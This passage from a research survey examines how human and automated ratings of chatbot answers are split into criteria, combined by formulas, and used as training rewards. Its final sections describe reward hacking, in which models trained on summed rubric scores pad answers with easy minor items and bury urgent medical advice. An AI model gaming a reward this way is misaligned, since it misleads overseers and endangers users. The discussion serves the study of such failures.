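Five methods of generating criteria recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the items they produced matched nothing on the human lists. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 sampled sets of criteria instead of 4, its agreement with people fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% agreement with two human-written criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight.

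The measured benefit is larger than it would be in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose prompts with hidden requirements and answers that look better than they are. A rater without good criteria is likely to pick the wrong answer in such pairs. The people who wrote the criteria and the people whose preferences served as the standard may also have shared assumptions about what makes a good answer.

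The result may not hold for human raters either. A person who sees that a checklist question is irrelevant can ignore it only if the protocol lets her make a final choice as well as fill in the checklist. Good criteria also don't guarantee a good verdict. Some automated raters marked an answer as failing an essential requirement but still chose it because its explanation was clearer. Even with the human-written criteria, the best rater was wrong on about 15% of pairs.

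### What splitting costs

The direct cost to the rater was modest in two of the experiments, at 10% more time for Quan's five criteria and 18 seconds for Shi and colleagues' claims. A company could instead spend the extra time on more raters. Suppose three people use the ordinary interface, each matches the standard 61.6% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would match it

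0.616³ + 3 × 0.616² × 0.384 = 67%

of the time. That is about the same as the 66.3% for one person with the claims, but it takes two additional people, each of whom has to read both answers. On these figures, the interface is the cheaper way to gain five points. It would look even better if the errors weren't independent, because a vote helps less when people make the same mistakes. The comparison leaves out the cost of generating the claims.

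Checking a long text clause by clause takes more effort. Krishna and colleagues' raters spent a median of 41 seconds on a clause, so a summary with 20 clauses could take about 14 minutes. Most of the work came at the beginning, while raters were still getting to know the source, and the first five clauses took 116 seconds each without highlights. Checking a random half of the clauses kept much of the original ranking of summaries (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full ratings) but increased the spread between raters by 30 to 40%. For biomedical articles, checking less than about a third of the clauses removed the advantage over whole-summary scores.

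Qin and colleagues compared the cost of different raters for their yes-or-no questions:

| Raters | Cost | Time | Answers matching the experts' majority | Pairs of chatbots ranked in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts | $1,416 | 24 hours | used as the standard | used as the standard |
| Crowd workers | $187.50 | 36 hours | 84% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | $19.40 | 1 hour | 89% | 3.0% |

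Even with narrow questions, crowd workers were less accurate than experts. They got 90% of the questions right for easy instructions and 81% for hard ones. Small error rates add up when an answer has many questions. If a rater gets each of six questions right 81% of the time and the errors are independent, all six will be right for only 0.81⁶ = 28% of answers. Some mistakes cancel out, but crowd workers and experts still disagreed on almost half of the pairs about which chatbot did better or whether they tied.

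Someone also has to write the questions. For InfoBench, one expert wrote each instruction with its questions and another checked them. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, is much larger. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, and physicians wrote the criteria for its 5,000 conversations. That effort makes sense for a test that many developers will reuse. It is harder to justify for training data, because each prompt needs its own questions and developers constantly need new prompts.

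Some teams still collect overall choices from experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted detailed criteria for judging long research reports on more than 5,000 questions, but considered it impractical to have experts write criteria for each one. Instead, 16 people with at least a master's degree chose the better of two reports, with at least three people judging each pair. The researchers then trained a model to write criteria that reproduced those choices. Criteria learned this way depend on the quality of the experts' overall judgments and may miss whatever the experts overlooked.

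The table brings together the main comparisons:

| Study | Task | Kind of split | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Choosing between answers based on documents | Checklist for each prompt, then overall choice | Fleiss' kappa | 0.04 with free choice, 0.32 with written criteria, 0.52 with the checklist |
| Quan | Choosing between creative texts | Five criteria, then overall choice | Agreement on the choice | About 5 points higher, 10% slower |
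| Qin and colleagues | Scoring how well answers follow instructions | Yes-or-no questions, combined by formula | Fleiss' kappa | 0.284 overall, 0.532 split |
| Huynh and colleagues | Scoring school essays | Four or five criteria | Kendall's tau between human overall and split scores | 0.591 to 0.681 |
| Huynh and colleagues | Scoring InfoBench answers | Yes-or-no questions | Kendall's tau between human overall and split scores | 0.534 |
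| Krishna and colleagues | Judging the faithfulness of long summaries | Text split into clauses, combined by formula | Spread between raters, out of 100 | From 18.5 to 6.8 for stories, from 11.8 to 7.3 for biomedical articles |
| Shi and colleagues | Choosing the more helpful answer | Text split into claims, then overall choice | Match with earlier human preferences | From 61.6% to 66.3%, 18 seconds slower |
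| Zhang and colleagues | Choosing between misleading pairs, with language models as raters | Model-written or human-written criteria | Match with human preferences | 22 to 28 points higher with human-written criteria |

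## Combining criterion ratings into one score

Raters in *LMUnit* completed a checklist and then chose the better answer themselves. *InfoBench* used a formula to turn the ratings into a score. The fourth premise is that recombining the ratings keeps what mattered in the overall judgment. Whether it holds depends partly on the formula, because a poor one can let errors in the ratings build up, or rank a bad answer above a good one even when every rating is correct.

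### How errors add up

The most common aggregation rule is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the criterion ratings, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1. Each rating contains some random error, and the errors carry over into the sum. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in rating i, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in ratings i and j, then

error variance of S = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

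The second sum covers every pair of criteria. It is zero if the errors are independent, and it grows if a rater who is too generous on one criterion tends to be too generous on the others, as with a halo effect.

Take four ratings with equal weights of 0.25 and errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent,

error variance = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5

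Four criteria form six pairs. If the errors correlate at 0.6,

error variance = 0.25 + 2 × 6 × 0.25² × 0.6 = 0.70, so the standard deviation is about 0.84

Adding criteria would hardly help in the second case, because with errors correlated at 0.6, the standard deviation stays above 0.77 no matter how many criteria there are.

Suppose raters score four criteria, each with an error of 1, and the scores are combined with equal weights. The combined score has an error of 0.5 if the errors are independent and 0.84 if they correlate at 0.6, so it is more precise than a single overall rating with an error of 1. With correlated errors, the overall rating is more precise if raters can judge the whole answer with an error below 0.84. It can also be more precise if the criteria are harder to judge than the whole. With an error of 1.3 on each criterion, the combined score has an error of 0.65 if the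 errors are independent but 1.09 if they correlate at 0.6. Unequal weights also reduce the benefit of combining ratings. If one criterion has a weight of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the error is 0.72 even with independent errors of 1, because the score depends mostly on one rating.

Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, studied decisions in which people rate options on several attributes and a formula adds up the ratings. They compared the error in the sum with the error in an overall rating and set out conditions under which splitting the judgment makes the result more consistent.

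*Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation* (Cho, 1992), a Virginia Tech dissertation, extended the theory to different numbers of attributes. With fixed, equal weights and independent errors, the error falls with the square root of the number of attributes. A second attribute cuts the error by 29%, a third cuts the remaining error by 18%, and a fourth cuts what then remains by 13%. If people also supply the weights, errors in the weights add to the total. In the worst case Cho considered, the sum of two ratings has an error 22% larger than that of one overall rating. Cho thinks this case is unlikely in practice because it requires that only one of the two attributes matters.

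The calculation also assumes that the attributes cover everything relevant and don't overlap. Cho expects mistakes in choosing attributes to become more common as more attributes are added, so that beyond some point further splitting would increase the total error.

### Testing the theory

*Random error in holistic evaluations and additive decompositions of multiattribute utility* (Ravinder, 1992) compared overall ratings with split ratings. One group evaluated options described by three attributes, and another evaluated options described by five. Both groups gave both kinds of ratings and repeated them later. The split ratings contained significantly less random error in both groups, and the number of attributes made no significant difference.

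That fits the formula if the errors were correlated. With a correlation of 0.6, going from three ratings to five reduces the error only from 0.86 to 0.82, which would be hard to detect in an experiment. With independent errors, it would fall from 0.58 to 0.45.

Cho tested a wider range of splits. Twenty-four students evaluated six imaginary jobs, each described by 12 facts such as its salary, travel and risk of dismissal. They rated every job from 0 to 100 in four ways, using one overall rating or separate ratings on 3, 6 or 12 attributes. In the three-attribute version, they rated the work, the compensation and the outlook. For the split ratings, students also judged how important each attribute was, and Cho calculated a weighted sum. The students repeated the whole exercise about two weeks later.

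| Ratings per job | Average change in a job's score | Change relative to overall rating | Theory, with equal weights and independent errors | Average correlation between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (overall) | 12.1 points | 100% | 100% | .64 |
| 3 | 8.8 points | 73% | 58% | .68 |
| 6 | 6.7 points | 56% | 41% | .76 |
| 12 | 6.0 points | 50% | 29% | .78 |

Splitting the judgments into separate attributes made the scores significantly steadier, though by less than the formula gives for equal weights and independent errors. Most of the improvement came from the first six attributes.

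The correlations instead measure whether the jobs kept their positions relative to one another. They also rose, but not significantly. Cho concludes that splitting may not make the order of people's preferences more consistent.

The two measures sometimes gave opposite results for the same student. One student's scores changed slightly more between sessions with 12 attributes than with overall ratings (11.1 points compared with 9.7), yet the correlation rose from .06 to .95. Another student's scores became steadier, but the correlation fell from .92 to .38. Of the 24 students, 21 had steadier scores with 12 attributes than with overall ratings, but only 16 had a higher correlation.

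A result of 16 out of 24 could be due to chance, but it doesn't show that splitting has no effect on order. Each correlation is very imprecise because it covers only six jobs, and the average rose at every step. A larger study might well have found a significant improvement.

### Steadier scores in the same order

Averaging criterion ratings reduces error but also brings the options' scores closer together, so the scores can become steadier without the ranking becoming more consistent. For example, a job with excellent pay and terrible hours gets a score close to that of a job that is mediocre on both.

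Suppose the four criteria are unrelated, so that an answer's accuracy gives no hint of its clarity. The true quality on each criterion varies between answers with a variance of 1, and each rating has an error variance of 1. A single rating given twice would correlate with itself at 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50. In the average of four ratings, the true variance falls to 0.25. If the errors are independent, the error variance also falls to 0.25, and the correlation is

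0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50

The typical change in a score has halved, but the order is no more consistent than before. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the correlation drops to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.70) = 0.26

An overall rating with the same true variance and error variance as a single criterion would therefore rank the answers more consistently than the sum, even though the sum has the smaller error. Averaging makes the ranking more consistent when the criteria rise and fall together, as in the earlier conference-talk calculation, because the true variance then shrinks much less.

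The distinction matters for AI training because most developers train on pairwise choices and keep only the winner and the loser. Suppose a rater scores two answers 70 and 60, then 50 and 40 two weeks later. Her scores dropped by 20 points, but the first answer won both times. If split ratings give the same answers 57 and 55, then 55 and 57, each score changed by only 2 points, but the winner changed. Steadier scores are still useful if a developer trains on the scores themselves or needs to know whether an answer meets a fixed standard.

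*An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (Morera, 1997) compared overall judgments with split judgments made by two methods. Whether splitting helped depended on the measure used: how stable the judgments were, how well the split and overall judgments matched, or how well each matched an objective standard.

### The case for equal weights

Adding ratings together requires choosing weights, and Dawes argued that equal weights usually work well. In the study of graduate students described earlier, equal weights predicted grades better than formulas that imitated individual judges. Cho summarizes three reasons Dawes and Corrigan gave in 1974 for why simple sums work: a higher value on each input goes with a better outcome, the inputs contain measurement error, and moderate departures from the best weights make little practical difference.

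The last reason depends on how the criteria relate to each other. Suppose the best weights for four criteria are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a developer uses 0.25 for each instead. If all the criteria vary equally, the two sets of scores correlate as follows:

| Correlation between any two criteria | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | .98 |
| 0 | .91 |
| −0.3 | .53 |

Equal weights work nearly as well as the best weights when people or answers rated high on one criterion tend to be rated high on the others, as is often true of applicants to graduate school. They work much worse when a gain on one criterion tends to mean a loss on another. Chatbot answers to the same prompt can have this trade-off, since a more complete answer is usually longer and harder to follow.

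In the blue sky example, the false answer wins by 8 points to 7 when the criteria have equal weights. If accuracy counted for twice as much as each of the other two criteria, the true answer would win by 11 to 8. The two answers tie when accuracy counts for 1.25 times as much, so a small change in a weight that perhaps nobody thought about can change which answer wins.

### Double counting and hidden weights

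Weighting every criterion equally can still give one aspect of an answer more influence than another. If a developer scores answers on accuracy, clarity, organization, tone and formatting, presentation gets 80% of the weight because four of the five criteria concern it. Criteria can also overlap. In HelpSteer2, correctness includes completeness, so adding a separate criterion for completeness would penalize a missing fact twice.

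Raters can introduce the same problem when they choose the weights themselves. Cho describes a 1983 experiment by Weber in which people evaluated cars on four or five attributes. The longer list split cost per mile into depreciation and yearly operating costs. People who used it gave these two parts more total weight than the others gave to cost per mile. Participants chose which list to use, so those who cared more about cost may have preferred the detailed version. In a later experiment by Weber and colleagues, people also gave more weight to whatever was described in more detail. A checklist with six questions about formatting and one about truth could have the same effect, even if raters decide how much each question should count.

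Differences in spread also change how much each criterion counts. If clarity scores vary three times as much as accuracy scores, clarity has three times as much influence on an equally weighted sum. If every answer gets the same score for coherence, coherence has no influence on which one wins, whatever its official weight. Developers can correct for this by dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation, but if nearly all the answers are coherent, this turns tiny differences in coherence into large ones, and much of the difference may be random error.

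Averaging people's preferred weights can produce a set that none of them would accept. Suppose one rater gives accuracy 90% of the weight and friendliness 10%, while another does the reverse. The average is 50% for each. If one answer is highly accurate but curt and the other is friendly but vague, each rater has a clear favorite, but the averaged weights may give both answers the same score. That could be a fair compromise between two members of the public with different tastes, but it makes less sense if the second rater didn't realize that the question was about a medicine.

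### A polished answer that is dangerously false

No choice of weights solves the problem of criteria that interact. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia to clean a bathroom. It isn't, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. Raters score three answers from 0 to 4:

- Answer C says that the mixture is safe and cleans better, in a friendly, well-organized paragraph.
- Answer D correctly warns the user, but puts the warning in the middle of a long digression.
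- Answer E gives the warning in plain words but names the wrong gas.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Organization | Tone | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Answer D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| Answer E | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 2 |

The ratings are all reasonable, but the dangerous answer has the highest sum. Other aggregation rules give different results:

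| Rule | Winner |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | C |
| Veto: reject any answer with accuracy below 3, then add up the scores | D |
| Minimum: compare the lowest scores | E |
| Pareto dominance: prefer an answer only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on one | None |
| Weighted sum, with accuracy counting three times as much | D |

**Veto.** A veto fits the case best, because charm can't make up for advice that could poison someone. But it works only if raters notice the fault. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed most of the factual errors in authoritative texts, so a veto based on their ratings would have let most of the false texts through. Small rating errors also matter more under a veto. If a rater gives answer E a 2 for accuracy instead of a 3, the veto rejects a useful warning.

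**Minimum.** Using the lowest rating as the score also rejects answer C, and nobody has to decide in advance which criterion is essential. But this rule treats every criterion as essential, so answer D loses to answer E because D is poorly organized. Checklists that accept an answer only if it meets every requirement work the same way. The minimum is also more sensitive to random error than the average. If an answer deserves the same score on four criteria and the rating errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 for the average and 0.7 for the lowest rating. The lowest rating is also about one point too low on average.

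**Pareto dominance** is the rule that Huynh and colleagues used for school essays. It avoids disputes over weights because it uses none, but it often gives no verdict. If the criteria are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two answers is better on every criterion is 2 × 0.5ⁿ for n criteria. That is 50% for two criteria, 12.5% for four and 0.2% for ten. The rule decides more pairs when ratings on the criteria rise and fall together. A developer could use it to select clear cases for training, but it would leave pairs that involve a trade-off undecided.

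**Learned weights.** Developers can also have people judge some answers overall and calculate which weights best reproduce those judgments. If this gives accuracy three times the weight of the other criteria, answer D gets 19 points, E gets 15 and C gets 12. The weights can only be as good as the overall judgments. In Hosking and colleagues' regression, factual errors lowered the overall score far less than refusals did, so weights learned from those scores would do little to prevent false answers.

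A large weight on accuracy also applies where it isn't needed. Naming the wrong gas lowers answer E's combined score by three points, as much as a drop in accuracy from 1 to 0 would, although that drop could be the difference between a confusing answer and a harmful one.

Suppose a fourth answer, F, makes the same false claim as C in the same friendly tone, but so confusingly that few users would follow it. It gets 0 for accuracy, 1 for clarity, 1 for organization and 4 for tone. Someone who wants to prevent harm should prefer F to C. But every weighted sum that rewards clarity and organization ranks C higher. Giving accuracy more weight doesn't help, because both answers score 0 for it. Pareto dominance also favors C, which scores at least as high on every criterion. A veto rejects both, and the minimum rule gives a tie.

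A formula can allow for the interaction by multiplying the scores instead of adding them. For example,

value = (accuracy − 2) × clarity

counts clarity in favor of an answer that is mostly true and against one that is mostly false. Answer D then gets 6, E gets 2, F gets −2 and C gets −8. Four criteria have six possible interactions of this kind, not counting those among three or more. To learn them from data, developers would need enough clear but false answers for the pattern to show, and raters who recognized that the answers were false.

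According to studies that Cho cites, plain sums often come very close to people's true preferences, even when the criteria interact somewhat. A close match on average is reassuring for ordinary cases, but it can hide a few serious mistakes. Answers like C may be rare, but a sum would still score them too highly even if it handled everything else correctly.

### When majorities and raters disagree

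When several people judge the same answer, developers also have to decide whether to combine the ratings across people or across criteria first, because the order can change the result.

Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is accurate and follows the instructions, and three raters judge it:

| | Accurate? | Follows the instructions? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
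| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Suppose an answer passes only if it is accurate and follows the instructions. Two of three raters say that it is accurate, and two say that it follows the instructions, but only one says both. If the developer takes a majority vote on each criterion and then applies the rule, the answer passes. If each rater applies the rule and the raters then vote on the result, it fails by two to one. Each rater is consistent, but the majority is not, because it says that the answer meets both criteria and that it fails. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

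Replacing majority voting with another kind of vote doesn't get rid of the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method can meet all of the following conditions for questions linked in this way:

- It works for every consistent set of individual judgments.
- It counts everyone's judgments equally.
- It decides each question only from the votes on that question, and by the same rule for all of them.
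- It always gives a complete and consistent set of verdicts.

A developer therefore has to give up one of them. A developer who derives the verdict from votes on the criteria gives up the third, because nobody's vote on the verdict itself counts.

Which procedure is better depends on which mistakes are worse. Suppose each rater judges each criterion correctly 70% of the time and all their errors are independent. The chance that the answer passes is then:

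| The answer in fact | Vote on each criterion | Vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both criteria | 61% | 49% |
| Meets one | 17% | 11% |
| Meets neither | 5% | 2% |

Voting on each criterion accepts more good answers than voting on the verdict, because the group corrects individual mistakes before they affect the verdict. But it also accepts more bad answers. A developer might make that tradeoff for ordinary writing tasks, but voting on the verdict is safer where a false answer could hurt someone.

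The developer no longer has this choice if different people judge each criterion, as Coyne recommends. A fact-checker who never looks at the instructions can't say whether the answer is acceptable overall, so the developer can only take a vote on each criterion. This is sensible if each group knows its own criterion best. But if the raters represent the public and their acceptance is what counts, the developer could approve answers that most of them would have rejected.

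A weighted sum avoids the dilemma. If everyone rates every criterion with the same weights, averaging over raters and then over criteria gives the same score as the reverse order. But a developer can't use a sum to require that an answer meet both criteria, and adding that requirement makes the order matter for numerical scores too. Suppose three raters score an answer on two criteria, and their pairs of scores are 4 and 4, 4 and 0, and 0 and 4. The average on each criterion is 2.67, so the lower of the two averages is 2.67. Taking each rater's lower score first gives 4, 0 and 0, which average 1.33.

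### Rating the criteria first and judging overall last

A developer can also let raters combine their own ratings after they have rated all the criteria. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) recommends this order for business decisions such as buying another company, and calls it the Mediating Assessments Protocol.

The decision makers first agree on a handful of key criteria. They then rate the option on each criterion, using only the evidence about that criterion and ignoring how important it is to the decision. As far as possible, they keep one rating from influencing another. They discuss the option as a whole and decide once they can see all the ratings together. They decide earlier only if they find a fact that settles the matter, such as accounting fraud at a company they want to buy. Kahneman and colleagues also suggest evaluating make-or-break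 criteria first. For a new technology, for example, people should ask whether it will work before asking what it will cost.

They advise against explicit weights because executives reject methods that seem mechanical, and because a person can take account of interactions between criteria. Someone who saw answer C's 0 for accuracy would reject the answer without a formula.

The protocol is modeled on structured job interviews, and its main precedent is a method that Kahneman developed for the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving each recruit an overall rating, which predicted later performance poorly. Kahneman had them rate six traits separately instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the earlier overall ratings had. The best prediction came from combining that average with an intuitive rating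 that interviewers gave after the six separate ones.

This supports delaying the overall judgment, but not relying on it alone. The army's best method combined a formula with a final impression, whereas the protocol for executives leaves the final decision to judgment. The army interviewers also changed several things at once, using fixed topics as well as separate ratings.

There is little direct evidence for the protocol itself. The article describes a venture capital firm that adopted it, whose members said it saved time and that several of their investment decisions were distinctly better. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effects will take years. People who have chosen a new procedure may also be inclined to see its benefits.

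The experiments described above in which people rated separate criteria before making an overall judgment had mixed results. Cornelius and Lyness's workers made worse overall judgments of their jobs after rating the tasks, and Einhorn's pathologists judged severity poorly even after rating nine features of each biopsy. But those workers had to give far more ratings than people who judge AI outputs usually do, and the pathologists had to make a much harder prediction. For AI outputs, Quan and *LMUnit* both found higher agreement when raters considered the criteria before choosing, though neither tested whether the final choices were more accurate.

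Combining the formula with a final overall rating, as in the army, takes little extra effort because raters have already done most of the work, but it may not reduce random error much. The sum from earlier has an error of 0.84. If the overall rating has an error of 1 and the two errors are independent, the average of the sum and the rating has an error of 0.65. If the errors correlate at 0.6, which is plausible when the same person has just given all the ratings, the average has an error of 0.82, only slightly less than the sum alone.

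The final verdict is more useful for catching faults that the criteria leave out. For example, a rater might notice that an accurate and well-written answer reveals someone's private address, although no criterion mentions privacy. But people also override formulas when they shouldn't, like the baseball experts who did worse than a simple rule. A developer could ask raters to name the fault whenever their verdict contradicts the formula, and have a second person check it. If the same fault keeps coming up, it probably needs its own criterion.

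## Training models on combined criterion scores

A formula that combines criterion scores can rank a fixed set of answers sensibly and still make a poor reward, because training changes the answers. The model learns to produce whatever scores well, including kinds of answers nobody had seen when choosing the criteria. Better agreement between raters therefore doesn't guarantee a better model. To find out whether split feedback helps, researchers have to train one model on split feedback and another on overall feedback, then compare their answers.

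### From criterion ratings to a reward

Developers can train a separate reward model for each criterion. Wu and colleagues did this for the three kinds of error their raters had marked. The relevance model gave each part of a sentence +1 if it predicted no error and −1 if it predicted one. The model for facts scored whole sentences the same way, and a third model scored the completeness of the whole answer. The researchers weighted the scores 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, then added them up. A short sentence that was relevant but false would earn 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2.

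Alternatively, one model can predict several scores at once, which a formula then combines. HelpSteer2's five ratings suit this method.

The third method needs no reward model. An automated rater checks each answer against a list of criteria written for the prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The rubric has two essential criteria (the right formula and the right dose), three important ones, one optional one and one about a common mistake. The weights used in training add up to 5.3 points. An answer that gets the dose wrong but meets the other six criteria still earns 4.3 points, or 81%.

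With this method, a language model often writes the criteria, and people may never rate an answer. The results are therefore evidence about automated raters, not about whether splitting judgments into single criteria improves human feedback.

### Training on people's judgments

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was an early project that collected judgments on single criteria. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), raters chose the response they preferred at each turn of a conversation. In a separate task, they received one rule, such as not making assumptions about the user, and tried to get the chatbot to break it. Ordinary comparisons would contain few violations of any one rule, so the second task should produce far more examples of rare violations.

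Wu and colleagues compared split feedback with overall feedback. The same group of workers marked errors to train one model and chose between whole answers to train the other. People then judged both models' answers to 200 questions. They found the split-feedback model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Its answers also contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant material. On overall quality, people preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. This difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be chance. However, the other model had an advantage on overall quality because it was trained on this kind of preference.

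Part of the improvement may come from splitting the text. The toxicity experiment split only the text, and the toxicity score was 0.081 when the model got a score for every sentence, compared with 0.130 when it got one score per output. The reward model for completeness gives better evidence about criteria, because it scored whole answers. It matched people's judgments on 70.9% of new pairs, while the one trained on overall choices matched them on 57.2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that overall judgments of long answers are more ambiguous. However, they derived the completeness pairs from the missing information that raters had marked, so those pairs may have been more clear-cut.

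In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers judge whole answers on two separate criteria. The workers first checked each answer for 14 kinds of harm, then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to commit a murder, a detailed plan ranks first for helpfulness and a refusal ranks first for harmlessness. Workers agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the harmlessness comparisons. Agreement was 61.7% when other workers gave a single overall preference on the same kind of material.

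The researchers trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained the chatbot on

helpfulness − λ × harm

During training, the weight λ rises while average harm is above a set limit and falls once harm is below it, so the chatbot can't make up for harmful answers just by being more helpful.

A chatbot trained on overall preferences also became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less. Dai and colleagues then tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low values improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even moderate values did worse than the changing weight. The chatbots with fixed and changing weights all trained on split feedback, so how the researchers combined the two scores mattered as well as the split. The researchers also used a safety classifier's output as the harm score, a method they attribute to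 the Sparrow paper, but this reduced harm much less efficiently.

GPT-4 judged those comparisons. People flagged 53.08% of the chatbot's answers as harmful before training and 2.45% after three rounds. No chatbot went through three rounds of training on overall preferences, so we can't tell how much of this drop came from splitting the judgments. The workers who split their judgments also supplied the safety labels, which gave the harm model additional information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will stay within the limit.

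### When finer scores don't help

In the first experiment in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that finer feedback made reward models for image generators worse, although they had expected it to improve them. The experiment used about 5,000 generated images that people had rated on how well each would work as a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image looked distorted or showed the actions in the prompt, and then predicted the rating from a weighted sum of the attributes. The direct model was better at predicting people's ratings of new images.

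People supplied the overall ratings, but AI models supplied the attribute scores, which may not match what people see. Collins and colleagues also suggest that a weighted sum may be too simple, or that the attributes may have left out what people cared about.

They tested the last explanation with an artificial standard of quality, a short series of checks that labeled an image good or bad depending on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that predicted these three attributes first did better than the direct model. Adding the other attributes changed little, and a model with only those did far worse. In this design, the final score depends only on the predicted attributes, so a quality that none of them captures can't affect the reward.

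The direct model's advantage also disappeared when people compared the images that each reward model had picked. They preferred the direct model's choice in 25.6% of comparisons and the other model's in 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest. Asking about single attributes didn't make the comparisons much clearer. In 63.6% of cases people were unsure which image was more visually compelling, and in 98.6% they were unsure which was funnier. The eight attribute questions took an average of 186 seconds altogether, compared with 53 seconds for the overall question.

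*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds pairwise preferences to HelpSteer2's ratings. But comparing reward models trained on the two kinds of data would again confuse the effect of splitting with the effect of having people score responses rather than choose between them. A more direct test of splitting would compare a reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone with one trained on all five ratings.

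### One overall grade guided by a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, compared two ways of using the same rubric. In one, an automated rater checked each criterion and a formula added up the results using fixed weights. In the other, the rater read the whole rubric and gave the answer one grade from 1 to 10. Training on the single grade produced the best models overall. The researchers consider fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune.

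They also trained models on HealthBench's medical conversations, using a single grade from the automated rater each time but giving it different guidance:

| What the rater saw besides the question and answer | Trained model's HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
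| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rater never scored criteria separately in this comparison, so the gain of up to 12 points came from telling it what to look for. Part of the gain in the last row came from the information in the reference answer, which by itself raised the score by almost 8 points.

HealthBench scores answers with rubrics, which favors models trained on rubrics. In the main experiments, the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers in both training and the final test, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored higher on the test. Models trained with rubrics also did up to 7% better, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science test, where grading mistakes matter much less.

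### How training exploits a sum

Gunjal and colleagues used a training method called GRPO, as do the other rubric studies described below. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the reward for each is compared with the group's average. Training makes an answer more likely if its *advantage* is positive and less likely if it is negative:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

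Suppose the parent of a newborn with a fever asks for advice. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the parent to get medical help at once and 1 point for each of ten minor items, such as giving fluids or keeping a record of the temperature. The model writes four answers:

| Answer | Urgent advice | Minor items | Points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 7 | −0.22 |
| 2 | yes | 4 | 9 | +0.65 |
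| 3 | no | 10 | 10 | +1.09 |
| 4 | no | 4 | 4 | −1.53 |

Training increases the likelihood of answer 3 the most, although that answer leaves out the only advice that matters. Answer 1, which is short and correct, becomes slightly less likely.

Giving the urgent advice a larger weight would fix the problem in this group of answers, but it wouldn't always help. If all four answers left the advice out, they would all lose the same number of points, and subtracting the average would cancel the loss. Training would then favor answers based only on the minor items, even if the urgent advice were worth 50 points.

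*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) similarly argues that a reminder to drink water can earn as much reward as a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care, even though the reminder is much easier for a model to produce. The researchers tested this incentive before any training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Harmless rewording changed the reward by about one point.

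They then trained the model on summed criteria. *Coverage*, its score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. These were the kind of criteria it had trained on. *Appropriateness*, its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in a long text.

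Physicians wrote the criteria, but a language model applied them. Two language models that judged without a rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. But in science, one of them preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%, so a conclusion based on a single automated rater can be badly wrong.

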